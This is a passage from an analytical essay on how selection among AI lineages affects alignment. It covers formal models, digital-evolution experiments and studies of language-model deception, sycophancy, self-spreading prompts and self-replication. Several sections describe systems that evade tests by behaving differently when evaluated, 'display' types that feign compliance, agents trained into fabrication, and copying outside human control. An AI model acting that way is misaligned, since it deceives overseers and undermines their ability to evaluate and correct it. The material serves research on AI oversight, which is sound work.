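Suppose that a fully aligned lineage has only one rival, which is fully self-directed, and that full alignment reduces a lineage's growth factor by 5 percent. The aligned lineage's work makes people richer, and they buy 10 percent more computing power for AI of every kind. The self-directed lineage now grows by 1.10 times its usual factor, and the aligned lineage by $1.10\times0.95$ times that factor. The aligned lineage still shrinks by 5 percent relative to its rival in every generation, as it would if its work had not benefited people.

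Even if the benefit made both lineages grow faster than before, the aligned one would still shrink as a share of the population. The same happens if people rescue AI systems after a failure regardless of how they behaved. Lo and Zhao prove that selection then favors an aligned share of zero. Butler's argument is therefore incomplete, because AI can depend on people without gaining any advantage over its rivals by helping them. Selection favors an aligned lineage only if it receives something that self-directed lineages don't.

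### Alignment as a hedge

In the model, people help AI instances recover after a shared failure. Each generation has a probability $p$ of a *shock* that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared weights, a break in the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. In the customer-service company, this could be a server failure after which engineers decide which agents to restore from backup. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. The *targeting accuracy* $s$ is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0.5 if they choose at random. Instances can also recover to some extent without people, and $h$ is their capacity to restore themselves as a fraction of people's capacity to restore them.

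If each instance that people restore leaves one successor, and $m$ is the number of successors that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation, the average numbers of successors are as follows:

| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $s+h$ | $m(1-c)$ |
| Self-directed | $1-s+h$ | $m$ |

With a shock probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.05, a targeting accuracy of 0.99 and a self-restoration ratio of 0.1, an aligned instance leaves an average of 1.09 successors in a shock, and a self-directed one leaves 0.11. Because shocks are rare, alignment gains only about 0.02 successors from them when averaged over all generations, and it loses about $0.05m$ in normal times. Self-directed instances therefore leave more successors on average when $m$ is above 0.4.

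Alignment can spread anyway because the whole lineage shares the risk. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simpler example. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards finishing a task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards obeying a rule. Instances that take the wrong action leave no copies. An instance that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a lineage made up only of such instances dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80 percent of instances do the task and 20 percent obey the rule, even though the average instance succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If each instance faced its own separate risk, the lineage would grow fastest with every instance doing the task. If the risk is shared only half the time, it grows fastest with 88 percent doing the task.

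A lineage's growth factors multiply from one generation to the next, so its long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms, for the same reason that Harris's lineage exponent uses a geometric mean across generations. For a lineage with aligned share $a$, and with $r=2s-1$, the expected logarithm is

$$G(a)=p\ln(1-s+h+ra)+(1-p)\ln\big(m(1-ca)\big).$$

The first term rises with $a$ and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share that selection favors:

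$$a^*=\underbrace{\frac{p}{c}}_{\text{hedge}}-\underbrace{(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}}-\underbrace{(1-p)\frac{h}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}.$$

If the result is negative, the favored share is 0, and if it is above 1, the favored share is 1. The *hedge* is the value of alignment as insurance, which is high when shocks are frequent and alignment is cheap. *Leakage* is the protection that self-directed instances get because people mistake them for aligned ones. *Substitution* is the protection that a lineage provides for itself. With the numbers above,

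$$a^*=0.40-0.01-0.10=0.29.$$

In a normal generation, a mixed lineage with this share falls behind an entirely self-directed one by about 1.5 percent. In a shock, it keeps 0.394 successors per instance against the rival's 0.11, so it gains on the rival by a factor of 3.6. Over 100 generations with two shocks, the average number, its size relative to the rival about triples. But there is a 13 percent chance that 100 generations pass without a shock, in which case its relative size falls to less than a quarter of its starting value. A long period without shocks can therefore make alignment look like a losing trait, because its advantage appears only in shocks.

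The favored share falls to zero when $h$ reaches 0.39, when AI systems are still less than half as good as people at restoring themselves. Less accurate targeting also reduces the share. With $h$ still at 0.1, it falls from 0.29 to about 0.16 if accuracy drops to 90 percent, and to zero at about 83 percent.

More reliable technology has the same effect, because the hedge shrinks as shocks become rarer. If the shock probability were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the hedge would be only 0.04, less than the deduction for substitution alone, and selection would favor zero alignment. Nobody has good data on how often such shocks happen. Lo and Zhao say they lack a record of failures that would eliminate every instance that people didn't restore. The share also depends on what counts as a generation, since $p$ and $c$ are amounts per cycle.

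The formula assumes that instances choose independently. A lineage whose instances all act alike can't hedge by splitting them between the two actions.

Rewards in normal times are a stronger incentive than rescue. Suppose people also give extra computing power to the instances they judge aligned, with the same 99 percent accuracy. A reward worth 2 percent of an instance's normal yield raises the favored share from 0.29 to about 0.55. At about 5.1 percent, the expected extra reward covers the whole cost of alignment, and selection favors full alignment even if shocks are very rare. Under Hamilton's rule in biology, selection favors helping a relative if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. Lo and Zhao compare the condition for full alignment to this rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness.

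This gives some support to Cowen's argument that customers will select for AI that serves them. But accuracy in the formula concerns real benefit, so rewarding flattery lowers accuracy even when customers are satisfied.

### How the advantage disappears

Lo and Zhao examine three ways in which selection itself could remove the conditions that favor alignment.

A lineage can invest in its own recovery directly, for example by building backup systems, or indirectly by helping people. It does better with whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. In the example, each unit spent on alignment produces $r/c=19.6$ units of extra restoration. The lineage does best to invest in itself only if doing so produces more than that, and once it does, the favored aligned share drops to zero at once. A lineage with no initial capacity for self-restoration would spend about 2 percent of its resources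 on protection both before and after the switch, but people would no longer benefit from that spending afterward.

Alignment can also disappear without any new technology if AI systems multiply while the total amount of human help stays the same. Help per instance then falls and $h$ rises. In the example, the favored share falls from 0.29 to 0.19 when the AI population doubles, and to zero when it has grown 3.9-fold. The loss is permanent if self-directed AI can grow in the long run without human help, because the population then eventually stays above the size at which alignment disappears. Otherwise, shocks keep the population from growing without limit, and alignment may return when the population is small enough.

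This dilution applies to help that has to be divided up, such as replacement chips or an engineer's time, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume help that doesn't have to be divided in a later part of their model, so the dilution result depends on what AI systems need after a failure.

The third threat is free-riding among people. Checking how an AI behaved takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the alignment it encourages. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check before deciding which AIs to help, which reduces their own reproduction, while others help at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who check always do worse and eventually disappear. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. In the example, people who check with 99 percent accuracy must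 make about 67 percent of the decisions about which AIs to restore, or selection favors no alignment at all. An even larger share of people would have to check before their private benefit made up for the reproduction they lose.

Differences in birth rates are an odd way to explain how people come to check software. A company can start auditing its AI systems next week, and a government can require every company to do so, while Lo and Zhao's human types change only over human generations. The incentive problem is still real, because a company that pays for audits may make the market safer for competitors that pay for none. The model leaves out the laws and shared funds that people often use to solve such problems, so its conclusion that checking disappears holds only where people don't use them.

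### Enough alignment for people to survive

An aligned share of 0.29 means that 71 percent of instances do nothing for people. To find out whether people could live with that, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human population growth:

$$\text{human growth}=\gamma+\Lambda\big[a\beta_+-(1-a)\beta_-\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the growth rate without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit from aligned activity, and $\beta_-$ is the harm from self-directed activity. The exposure $\Lambda$ rises with the number of AI instances per person. If it can rise without limit, the human population keeps growing only if the aligned share is above

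$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}.$$

If exposure has a limit, people's own growth can offset some harm, so the required share is lower. Without a limit, the required share is one half when aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and a share of 0.29 would be enough only if the harm were less than about 41 percent of the benefit. Selection can therefore maintain some alignment while the human population declines to zero.

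The conditions for survival are stricter than those for having any alignment. In the example, some alignment persists until self-restoration reaches 0.39 of human capacity. If the required share were 0.2, survival would require self-restoration to stay below 0.19 of human capacity.

These survival results depend on the equation for human growth, which economists call a reduced form because it specifies the effect of AI activity without deriving it from production, wages or the use of land and energy. The equation also assumes that self-directed activity harms people. An AI that spends all its resources on copying itself might do great harm by taking electricity that people need, or very little if electricity is plentiful. If $\beta_-$ is close to zero, so is the required share. The formula for the hedge doesn't depend on this equation as long as people's capacity to help is fixed.

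If that capacity instead grows with the human population, the two populations can reinforce each other's growth or decline. More people can offer more help, which makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and alignment in turn helps people multiply. When the human population shrinks, people can offer less help, so alignment becomes less valuable to AI lineages. The outcome can depend on luck, as Lo and Zhao found in a simulation with a shock probability of 0.10, a cost of 0.20 and a targeting accuracy of 0.98. The favored share started below the required share of 0.32 because people's capacity to help was still small compared with AI's own.

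Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52 percent of them, people won the race within ten human generations, meaning that the favored share rose above 0.32, after which the human population grows without limit. They plot one run that people won and one that people lost. The winning run had five shocks in the first human generation, and the losing run had only one. The extra shocks held back the AI population, which gave people time to build their capacity to help. With fewer shocks, AI became so numerous that its harmful activity made the human population shrink before alignment rose far enough.

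AI that can't restore itself at all is much less dangerous in the model. If it harms people enough to reduce their numbers, it loses their help, and each later shock cuts the AI population more deeply. In one simulation, the favored share was 0.20, still below the required 0.32. The human population declined until the AI population collapsed, then recovered. Lo and Zhao prove that such AI can't drive the human population to zero if human help falls to zero as people disappear and AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit. So Butler was partly right, since complete dependence protects people from extinction even when it doesn't make AI kind enough to prevent a decline.

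Lo and Zhao also tested how often the favored share exceeds the required one across 400,000 random combinations of parameters. With no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times, it did so in 2.4 percent of cases. Lower costs of alignment raised this to 20.1 percent, and more frequent shocks raised it to 11.9 percent. A reward of 20 percent of normal yield raised it to 36.4 percent. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities that humanity will survive. The worked example is unusually favorable, since selection favored no alignment at all in 95 percent of the combinations at its self-restoration ratio of 0.1.

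### When penalties favor the appearance of compliance

At present, people can influence which AI systems spread without waiting for a shock, by refusing to run a system or giving it less computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty $\pi$, the fraction of its successors that an instance loses if evaluators judge it self-directed. The evaluators misjudge a fraction $\epsilon$ of instances. For simplicity, this part of the model has no shocks or rewards.

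Four types compete:

- The *self-directed* type ignores the controls and usually pays the penalty.
- The *compliant* type really helps people, at cost $c$, but sometimes pays the penalty because of an error.
- The *display* type is self-directed but spends $c_D$ on looking aligned, and never pays the penalty.
- The *escape* type spends $c_E$ on copying itself through channels that people don't control, and also never pays.

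Compliance beats open self-direction if

$$(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)>1-(1-\epsilon)\pi,$$

and it beats display if

$$(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)>1-c_D.$$

The condition for beating escape is the same, with $c_E$ in place of $c_D$. Suppose compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. The first condition then holds when the penalty is above about 0.123, and the second when it is below about 0.556. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed instance that receives no penalty.

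| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 (wins) | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 (wins) | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 (wins) |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty fails because it reduces an instance's successors by less than good behavior does. A very strong penalty also fails, because compliant instances sometimes receive it by mistake, while those that only appear compliant never do. At a penalty of 0.9, these mistakes reduce the compliant type's successors by 9 percent, which is more than the other type loses through the extra effort of pretending.

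The upper limit therefore comes from errors in evaluation, and better evaluation can remove it. If evaluators misjudge only one instance in twenty, compliance wins for every penalty above about 0.11. Making deception more burdensome has a similar effect. But if the burden of display is less than about 0.111, no penalty can make compliance win at the original error rate. A regulator who knows only that systems are misbehaving can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty, and may do better to improve the evaluations first.

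Harris's theorem has no such window because it assumes that deceiving evaluators carries no penalty, so deception always adds to fitness. Lo and Zhao's version depends on a different simplification, that display fools evaluators every time and carries a fixed penalty. Real evaluators could learn to recognize display, and real AI systems could learn to reduce its penalty.

Penalties also require people who can manage without the AI they want to restrict. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another hedge, which reduces reproduction in normal times but protects people when AI fails. If failures are rare, selection among people favors relying on AI, and the largest penalty they can impose shrinks along with their independence. In one example, staying independent reduces people's reproduction by 30 percent, real compliance reduces AI's by 20 percent, and fully independent people could impose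 a 50 percent penalty. People then keep enough independence to make compliance worthwhile for AI only if the chance of a serious AI failure exceeds 12 percent per human generation, even with perfect evaluation. As with free-riding, governments could pay to maintain the skills needed for independence even if individuals have no reason to.

### After controls end

Suppose that the controls work and nearly every AI system is really aligned. If people then lose control over copying, or give it up, selection depends on whatever help and rewards remain. If people help at random and give no rewards, alignment is only a cost. With a cost of 0.05, 50 AI generations per human generation and few shocks, the number of fully aligned instances relative to self-directed ones changes in one human generation by a factor of about

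$$0.95^{50}\approx0.077.$$

A population that starts with 90 percent aligned and 10 percent self-directed instances would be 41 percent aligned after one human generation and 5 percent aligned after two, even if no instance changed its behavior. If controls had favored appearing to comply over actually complying, the population would never have been aligned, and it would stop appearing aligned without this delay.

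Erosion is slower if people go on rewarding alignment to some extent. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which targeted help continued after controls ended, but favored less alignment than the controls had. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation in every case, but the long-run shares were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The median time to come close to these values was between 12 and 45 human generations. In the second case the required share was one third, so the population would look safe for centuries before having too little alignment. This delay is also a reason to be cautious about Lo and Zhao's results on coexistence, most of which assume that AI behavior moves to the favored share immediately.

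The outcome depends on when people begin to target their help. If people help at random for 50 generations, the earlier lineage with an aligned share of 0.29 falls to about half its former size relative to a fully self-directed rival. Once they start targeting with 99 percent accuracy, the lineage needs about 64 generations on average to return to its former relative size. If it has died out in the meantime, better targeting can't bring it back unless someone or some chance variation recreates it.

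All these times assume that lineages keep their inherited policies and that only their numbers change. AI systems that learn could adapt much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in an environment where the best probability of taking some action suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At first, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best probability. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of its shortfall in growth. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on what they learned, it needs about 22. If they also generate and test one modified version of their behavior per generation, it needs about 6. At two generations a year, adaptation would take more than 70 years with selection alone and about 3 years with all three mechanisms.

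Faster adaptation helps people only if the AI systems adapt to the right target. In the same paper, a system that learns from a faulty evaluation converges on what the evaluation rewards, and more search only makes it converge sooner. Selection on real results can still correct the population if some lineage has the right behavior, but it corrects small errors slowly. If the evaluation favors a probability of 0.55 when 0.60 is best, the mistaken lineage falls behind the correct one by only about 0.5 percent per generation, while a lineage that stays at 0.40 falls behind by about 8 percent.

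Further training can also undo good conduct within a single lineage. Brennan and colleagues modeled an AI that counts how often its environment has rewarded it for following a rule and for breaking it, then follows or breaks the rule in proportion to those counts. Suppose that people reward it 1,000 times for following the rule, and that it then enters a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. Half of its instances will break the rule once it has been rewarded 1,000 times for doing so. But if an evaluator checks one instance after each of these rewards, a violation is more likely than not to have appeared by the 37th check, or by the fourth round if the evaluator checks 100 instances each time.

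An AI that gradually forgets is easier to corrupt. If each new experience moves its behavior a tenth of the way towards what was just rewarded, seven task-only rewards are enough to reverse the habit, however long people spent teaching it. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found that both the training target and the retention of experience affected how well the conduct lasted. They don't claim that the same mechanism operates in deployed language models. A built-in prohibition would avoid this erosion because no later reward could weaken it, but it would also stay in place if the people who wrote it had made a mistake.

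## What experiments and deployed systems have shown

The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao include quantities that nobody has measured in a real AI population, such as how much an agent gains by misleading its evaluators. Experiments and incidents can test individual claims in the argument, though none tests all of them together. These claims are that selection produces evasion in systems without aims, that competition makes language models less honest, that users' choices shape later models, and that AI systems can copy themselves.

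### Evasion without intent

Thomas Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions, which copied itself into free memory with occasional random errors. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the copying instructions and ran those of their neighbors instead, which let them reproduce faster as long as they had neighbors to exploit. Although none of these programs was long enough to plan, some then became immune to the parasites, and others captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

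Avida is a later platform in which self-copying programs earn extra processor time by solving small logic problems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop his Avida programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment supplied different inputs from the main one and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs.

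Ofria then made the inputs in both environments alike. Programs soon evolved that solved the rewarded problems only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test and then copied themselves quickly. A program that speeds up half the time has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten independent tests, while one that speeds up a tenth of the time has a 35 percent chance. More testing therefore also favors programs that misbehave less often. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along lineages in the main environment.

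Ofria's programs had no selfish goal to hide, which bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that hidden selfishness presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. The programs needed one trait that made them copy themselves more outside the test and another that suppressed copying inside it, and random mutation supplied both. But they had many generations to acquire these traits, and every extra copy outside the test counted directly towards their fitness. It is not obvious that either condition holds for today's language models.

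Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated the same problem in the abstract. Each model in the population held "beliefs", and each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. When the two were unrelated, a quarter of the available beliefs were deceptive, meaning they scored well but did harm, and selection on the test raised their share to about 35 percent. When the test measured true value perfectly, their share fell to zero. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and involve no language models, but they agree with Ofria's experience in one respect: Eicher found significant reductions in deception only when the tests changed over time and the evaluators also improved.

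### Populations of language models

The cleanest demonstration so far of selection among language-model agents is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and received 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote a prompt for its replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

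One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored wrong answers but charged one unit for every token (a fragment of text) an agent produced. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned for either market.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
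| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing penalized accuracy itself. Working through a problem step by step gives better answers but uses more tokens, so accuracy had a negative covariance with fitness in the Price equation. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

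This experiment is convincing because it included populations without selection, in which two random agents were replaced each round. Accuracy in these populations rose by 29 points, perhaps because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. About half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines might therefore have happened without selection. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome any tendency toward more elaborate prompts. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

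Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents, which were useless but cheap to run, to the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes. The agents fit his behavioral definition, but they sought no power and would have been easy to correct. The researchers also chose the payment rules and a task in which they knew length and accuracy were linked. Still, a company in a real market can also select for low running costs and get bad answers as a side effect, especially where customers don't check them.

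In that experiment, a separate program did all the copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gave language models a larger part in their own reproduction. Each tiny model produces a text that is both the instructions for building its offspring and the offspring's training data. Errors in the text act as mutations. A population of 100 such models started with a replicator whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations the figure was 92 percent, and every surviving lineage carried the same two mutations.

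An earlier run chose parents by copying speed alone. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places, and the population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring couldn't reproduce. This is an extreme case of the gap between immediate success and Harris's lineage exponent.

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer. He selected one for its performance on a block-catching task, and it improved steadily. Another carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions about them. If an escaped AI passed on its safety training with similar errors, and nothing selected for that training, the training would presumably decay too, though copying the weights exactly would preserve it.

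### Competing for an audience's approval

Customers can choose a rival's text over one written by a commercial language model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning texts, and the other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both texts.

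Training usually made the models more successful and often made them less honest. The headline figures are relative increases. For example, the 188.6 percent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. The table shows average relative changes across both models and both training methods.

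| Behavior | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

The evidence for some of the individual effects is weak. The abstract's 14 percent rise in deceptive sales pitches is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. A language model judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence for more populism and more misrepresentation is better, since both rose on average with either audience.

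Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which is close to its success rate with the simulated audience. So the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. But the participants only read the descriptions and could not buy the product, find that a description was false and avoid the seller next time.

Training of this kind is only partly a case of selection. The texts vary, the audience rejects some of them, and the winners influence what the model writes next. But a single model writes both texts, so there is no population of models in which one variant displaces another. Updating the model's weights may also change its behavior in situations that no audience has judged. The second method also teaches the model why people disliked the losing texts, which selection alone could not do. The experiment therefore supports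 the claim that competing for approval can reward deception, but it provides little evidence about whether deceptive lineages would take over.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a setting where fabrication is easier to identify. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. Training rewarded the models only for shifting a simulated juror's belief. Against a skeptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which the models had not trained on.

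Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so models could win without lying, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. Not all the fabrications were lies, because the models became worse at recognizing false claims as training went on. Combining guidance on honest persuasion, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct gave a better balance than any one of these measures alone. The study used the same language model to play the juror and count the fabrications, which is one weakness.

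Two other experiments point the same way, the second more weakly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training bargaining agents to maximize their own gains made them more deceptive, although the training did not reward deception itself. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training a second model to serve a business's interests raised its deception rate only from 21 percent to between 23 and 25 percent, while training it for honesty lowered the rate to 17 or 18 percent. The researchers call this directional evidence but do not call it a replication.

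Simulated audiences have another defect. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared them with real purchase outcomes and found that they imitated eventual buyers well but kept engaging where real non-buyers would stall, deflect or fall silent. A seller trained on such customers never learns the consequences of annoying people. It is hard to say whether this makes the level of deception in these experiments too high or too low, but it removes one of the main ways customers could select for honesty.

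### Sellers that revise their own claims

Agents can also adapt by rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts, reflect on the result and revise their strategies. When the models had no instruction about honesty, their win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent. The share of their turns that contained deception also rose, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5.

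The researchers call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that resists invasion by rivals once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent revised its strategy only once and strategies didn't compete to be copied over generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won every contest under honest guidance, though it still deceived in about 40 percent of its turns. But deceptive strategies transferred better to new kinds of contract, which is a stronger reason to expect them to spread if agents shared strategies.

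In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, compete for buyers that were AI agents. The researchers first ran every tool on every question to learn which tools could answer it. Then, in each round, a seller agent rewrote each tool's description. It could see its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and its only instruction was to get its own tool chosen more often.

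Sellers run by every model came to claim more than their tools delivered. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final descriptions on Amazon averaged 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, while no other model's descriptions averaged more than 0.8. Buyers still got their questions answered with the other four models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, barely above the 28 percent they would have achieved by choosing at random.

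Copying the descriptions that sell best is close to natural selection among texts, since popular wording appears in more later descriptions. But the sellers could see what was popular and imitate it deliberately. The differences between models also show that competition alone did not determine the outcome, which gives some support to those who hope better-aligned models will help. The buyers were also unusually helpless because they saw no vendor names, had no record of past purchases and started every task afresh, so no seller could lose its reputation.

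### Users as selectors

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd business plans and people's decisions to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

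In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the change as losing a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints, and said it had found no increase in flattery in its tests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

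These events are documented, but calling them natural selection is an interpretation, and it fits some of them better than others. The April trial selected between versions according to how users reacted, and a harmful trait passed. In August, users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service longer than OpenAI intended, which makes it a self-propagating variant in the sense used here, whether or not anything in the model aimed at this. The warmer GPT-5 suggests that a popular trait can also reach a successor. But the flattering April version never came back, and OpenAI controlled every release. The episode resembles selective breeding in which the breeder temporarily selected for the wrong trait and then corrected the mistake.

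### Self-spreading personas

Some users went further than asking a company to keep a model and tried to spread chatbot personas. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* collected Reddit posts by people whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas preoccupied with spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Many posted manifestos they had written with their chatbots. Some also shared prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to awaken a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

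The posts and shared prompts exist, and a persona could spread through them. Lopez interprets the persona as using people the way a parasite uses its host. But a model that tended toward such themes may also have produced them independently in thousands of conversations, after which lonely or spiritually inclined users found one another. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether people who received a seed developed a more similar persona than those who did not, and whether the seeds that spread best became more common.

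Laboratory work makes the transmission more plausible. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models talk to themselves and to one another, and found text that caused whichever model received it to produce something similar. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) selected for this ability. They had a language model write and vary prompts promoting an idea, such as love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and kept the prompts that spread best among agents working on a shared software project.

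Some of these ideas took over. In one run, coding agents spent their time on a project to preserve whale song and recorded it in their memory files. Ideas about AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's prompt made it almost immune.

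The prompts tended to develop what Papadopoulos and colleagues call a "viral persona", with talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance, mirrors and echoes, whatever idea they promoted. This persona strongly resembles those Lopez described, but the resemblance doesn't prove that selection shaped both. The model that wrote the prompts had the goal of making a belief spread, and it may have associated such language with that goal. It may also have been trained on posts like those Lopez collected. The researchers conclude that such ideas are a real but currently limited risk.

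### The ability to copy

An AI that spreads through prompts still needs somebody else to run the model. Evaluations of self-replication test whether a system could obtain computers and run copies of itself without help. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides this ability into 20 kinds of task. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of them, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. It had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

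Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Those systems already had access to their own weights, which companies that sell closed models try hard to protect. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models spread by breaking into other computers, so the 2025 results probably understate what current systems can do.

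Hintze argues that an AI that replicates by copying its weights exactly cannot evolve, because its copies don't vary. Exact copying does prevent new traits from arising in the weights, but selection can still act on existing differences between models, or on prompts and memories, as in the customer-service company.

Other ways of reproducing would supply variation but have problems of their own. When Hintze's small models copied and mutated their own weights, their lineages broke down, stopped changing or improved only a little. Teaching a new model by example took billions of tokens and days of computing, even for one of the smallest pretrained language models, and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers this method infeasible for large models at present.

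Willingness to reproduce is separate from ability. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world with scarce energy reproduced without being told to, most of them soon after reaching the 150 energy units required. The researchers suggest "intrinsic reproductive drives" as an explanation. A simpler explanation is that the simulation offered reproduction as one of a few possible actions, and that language models were trained on much text about what creatures in such worlds do.

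### No sustained lineage in the open

The table compares the main cases by the conditions that an evolving population would have to meet.

| Case | What varied | What successors inherited | Duration | Who controlled copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Program code | Code with random errors | Many generations | Each program, inside Ray's computer |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Rewritten prompts | 25 rounds | The researchers' market rules |
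| Hintze, population run | Text that builds a small model | The text with copying errors | 16 generations | The models, inside a sandbox |
| El and Zou | Texts by one model | Habits learned from winning texts | One pass of training | The researchers |
| GPT-4o | Model versions | Perhaps some of its warmth | A few releases | OpenAI |
| Lopez's personas | Seeds and styles of conversation | A loose imitation | Months | Many separate users |
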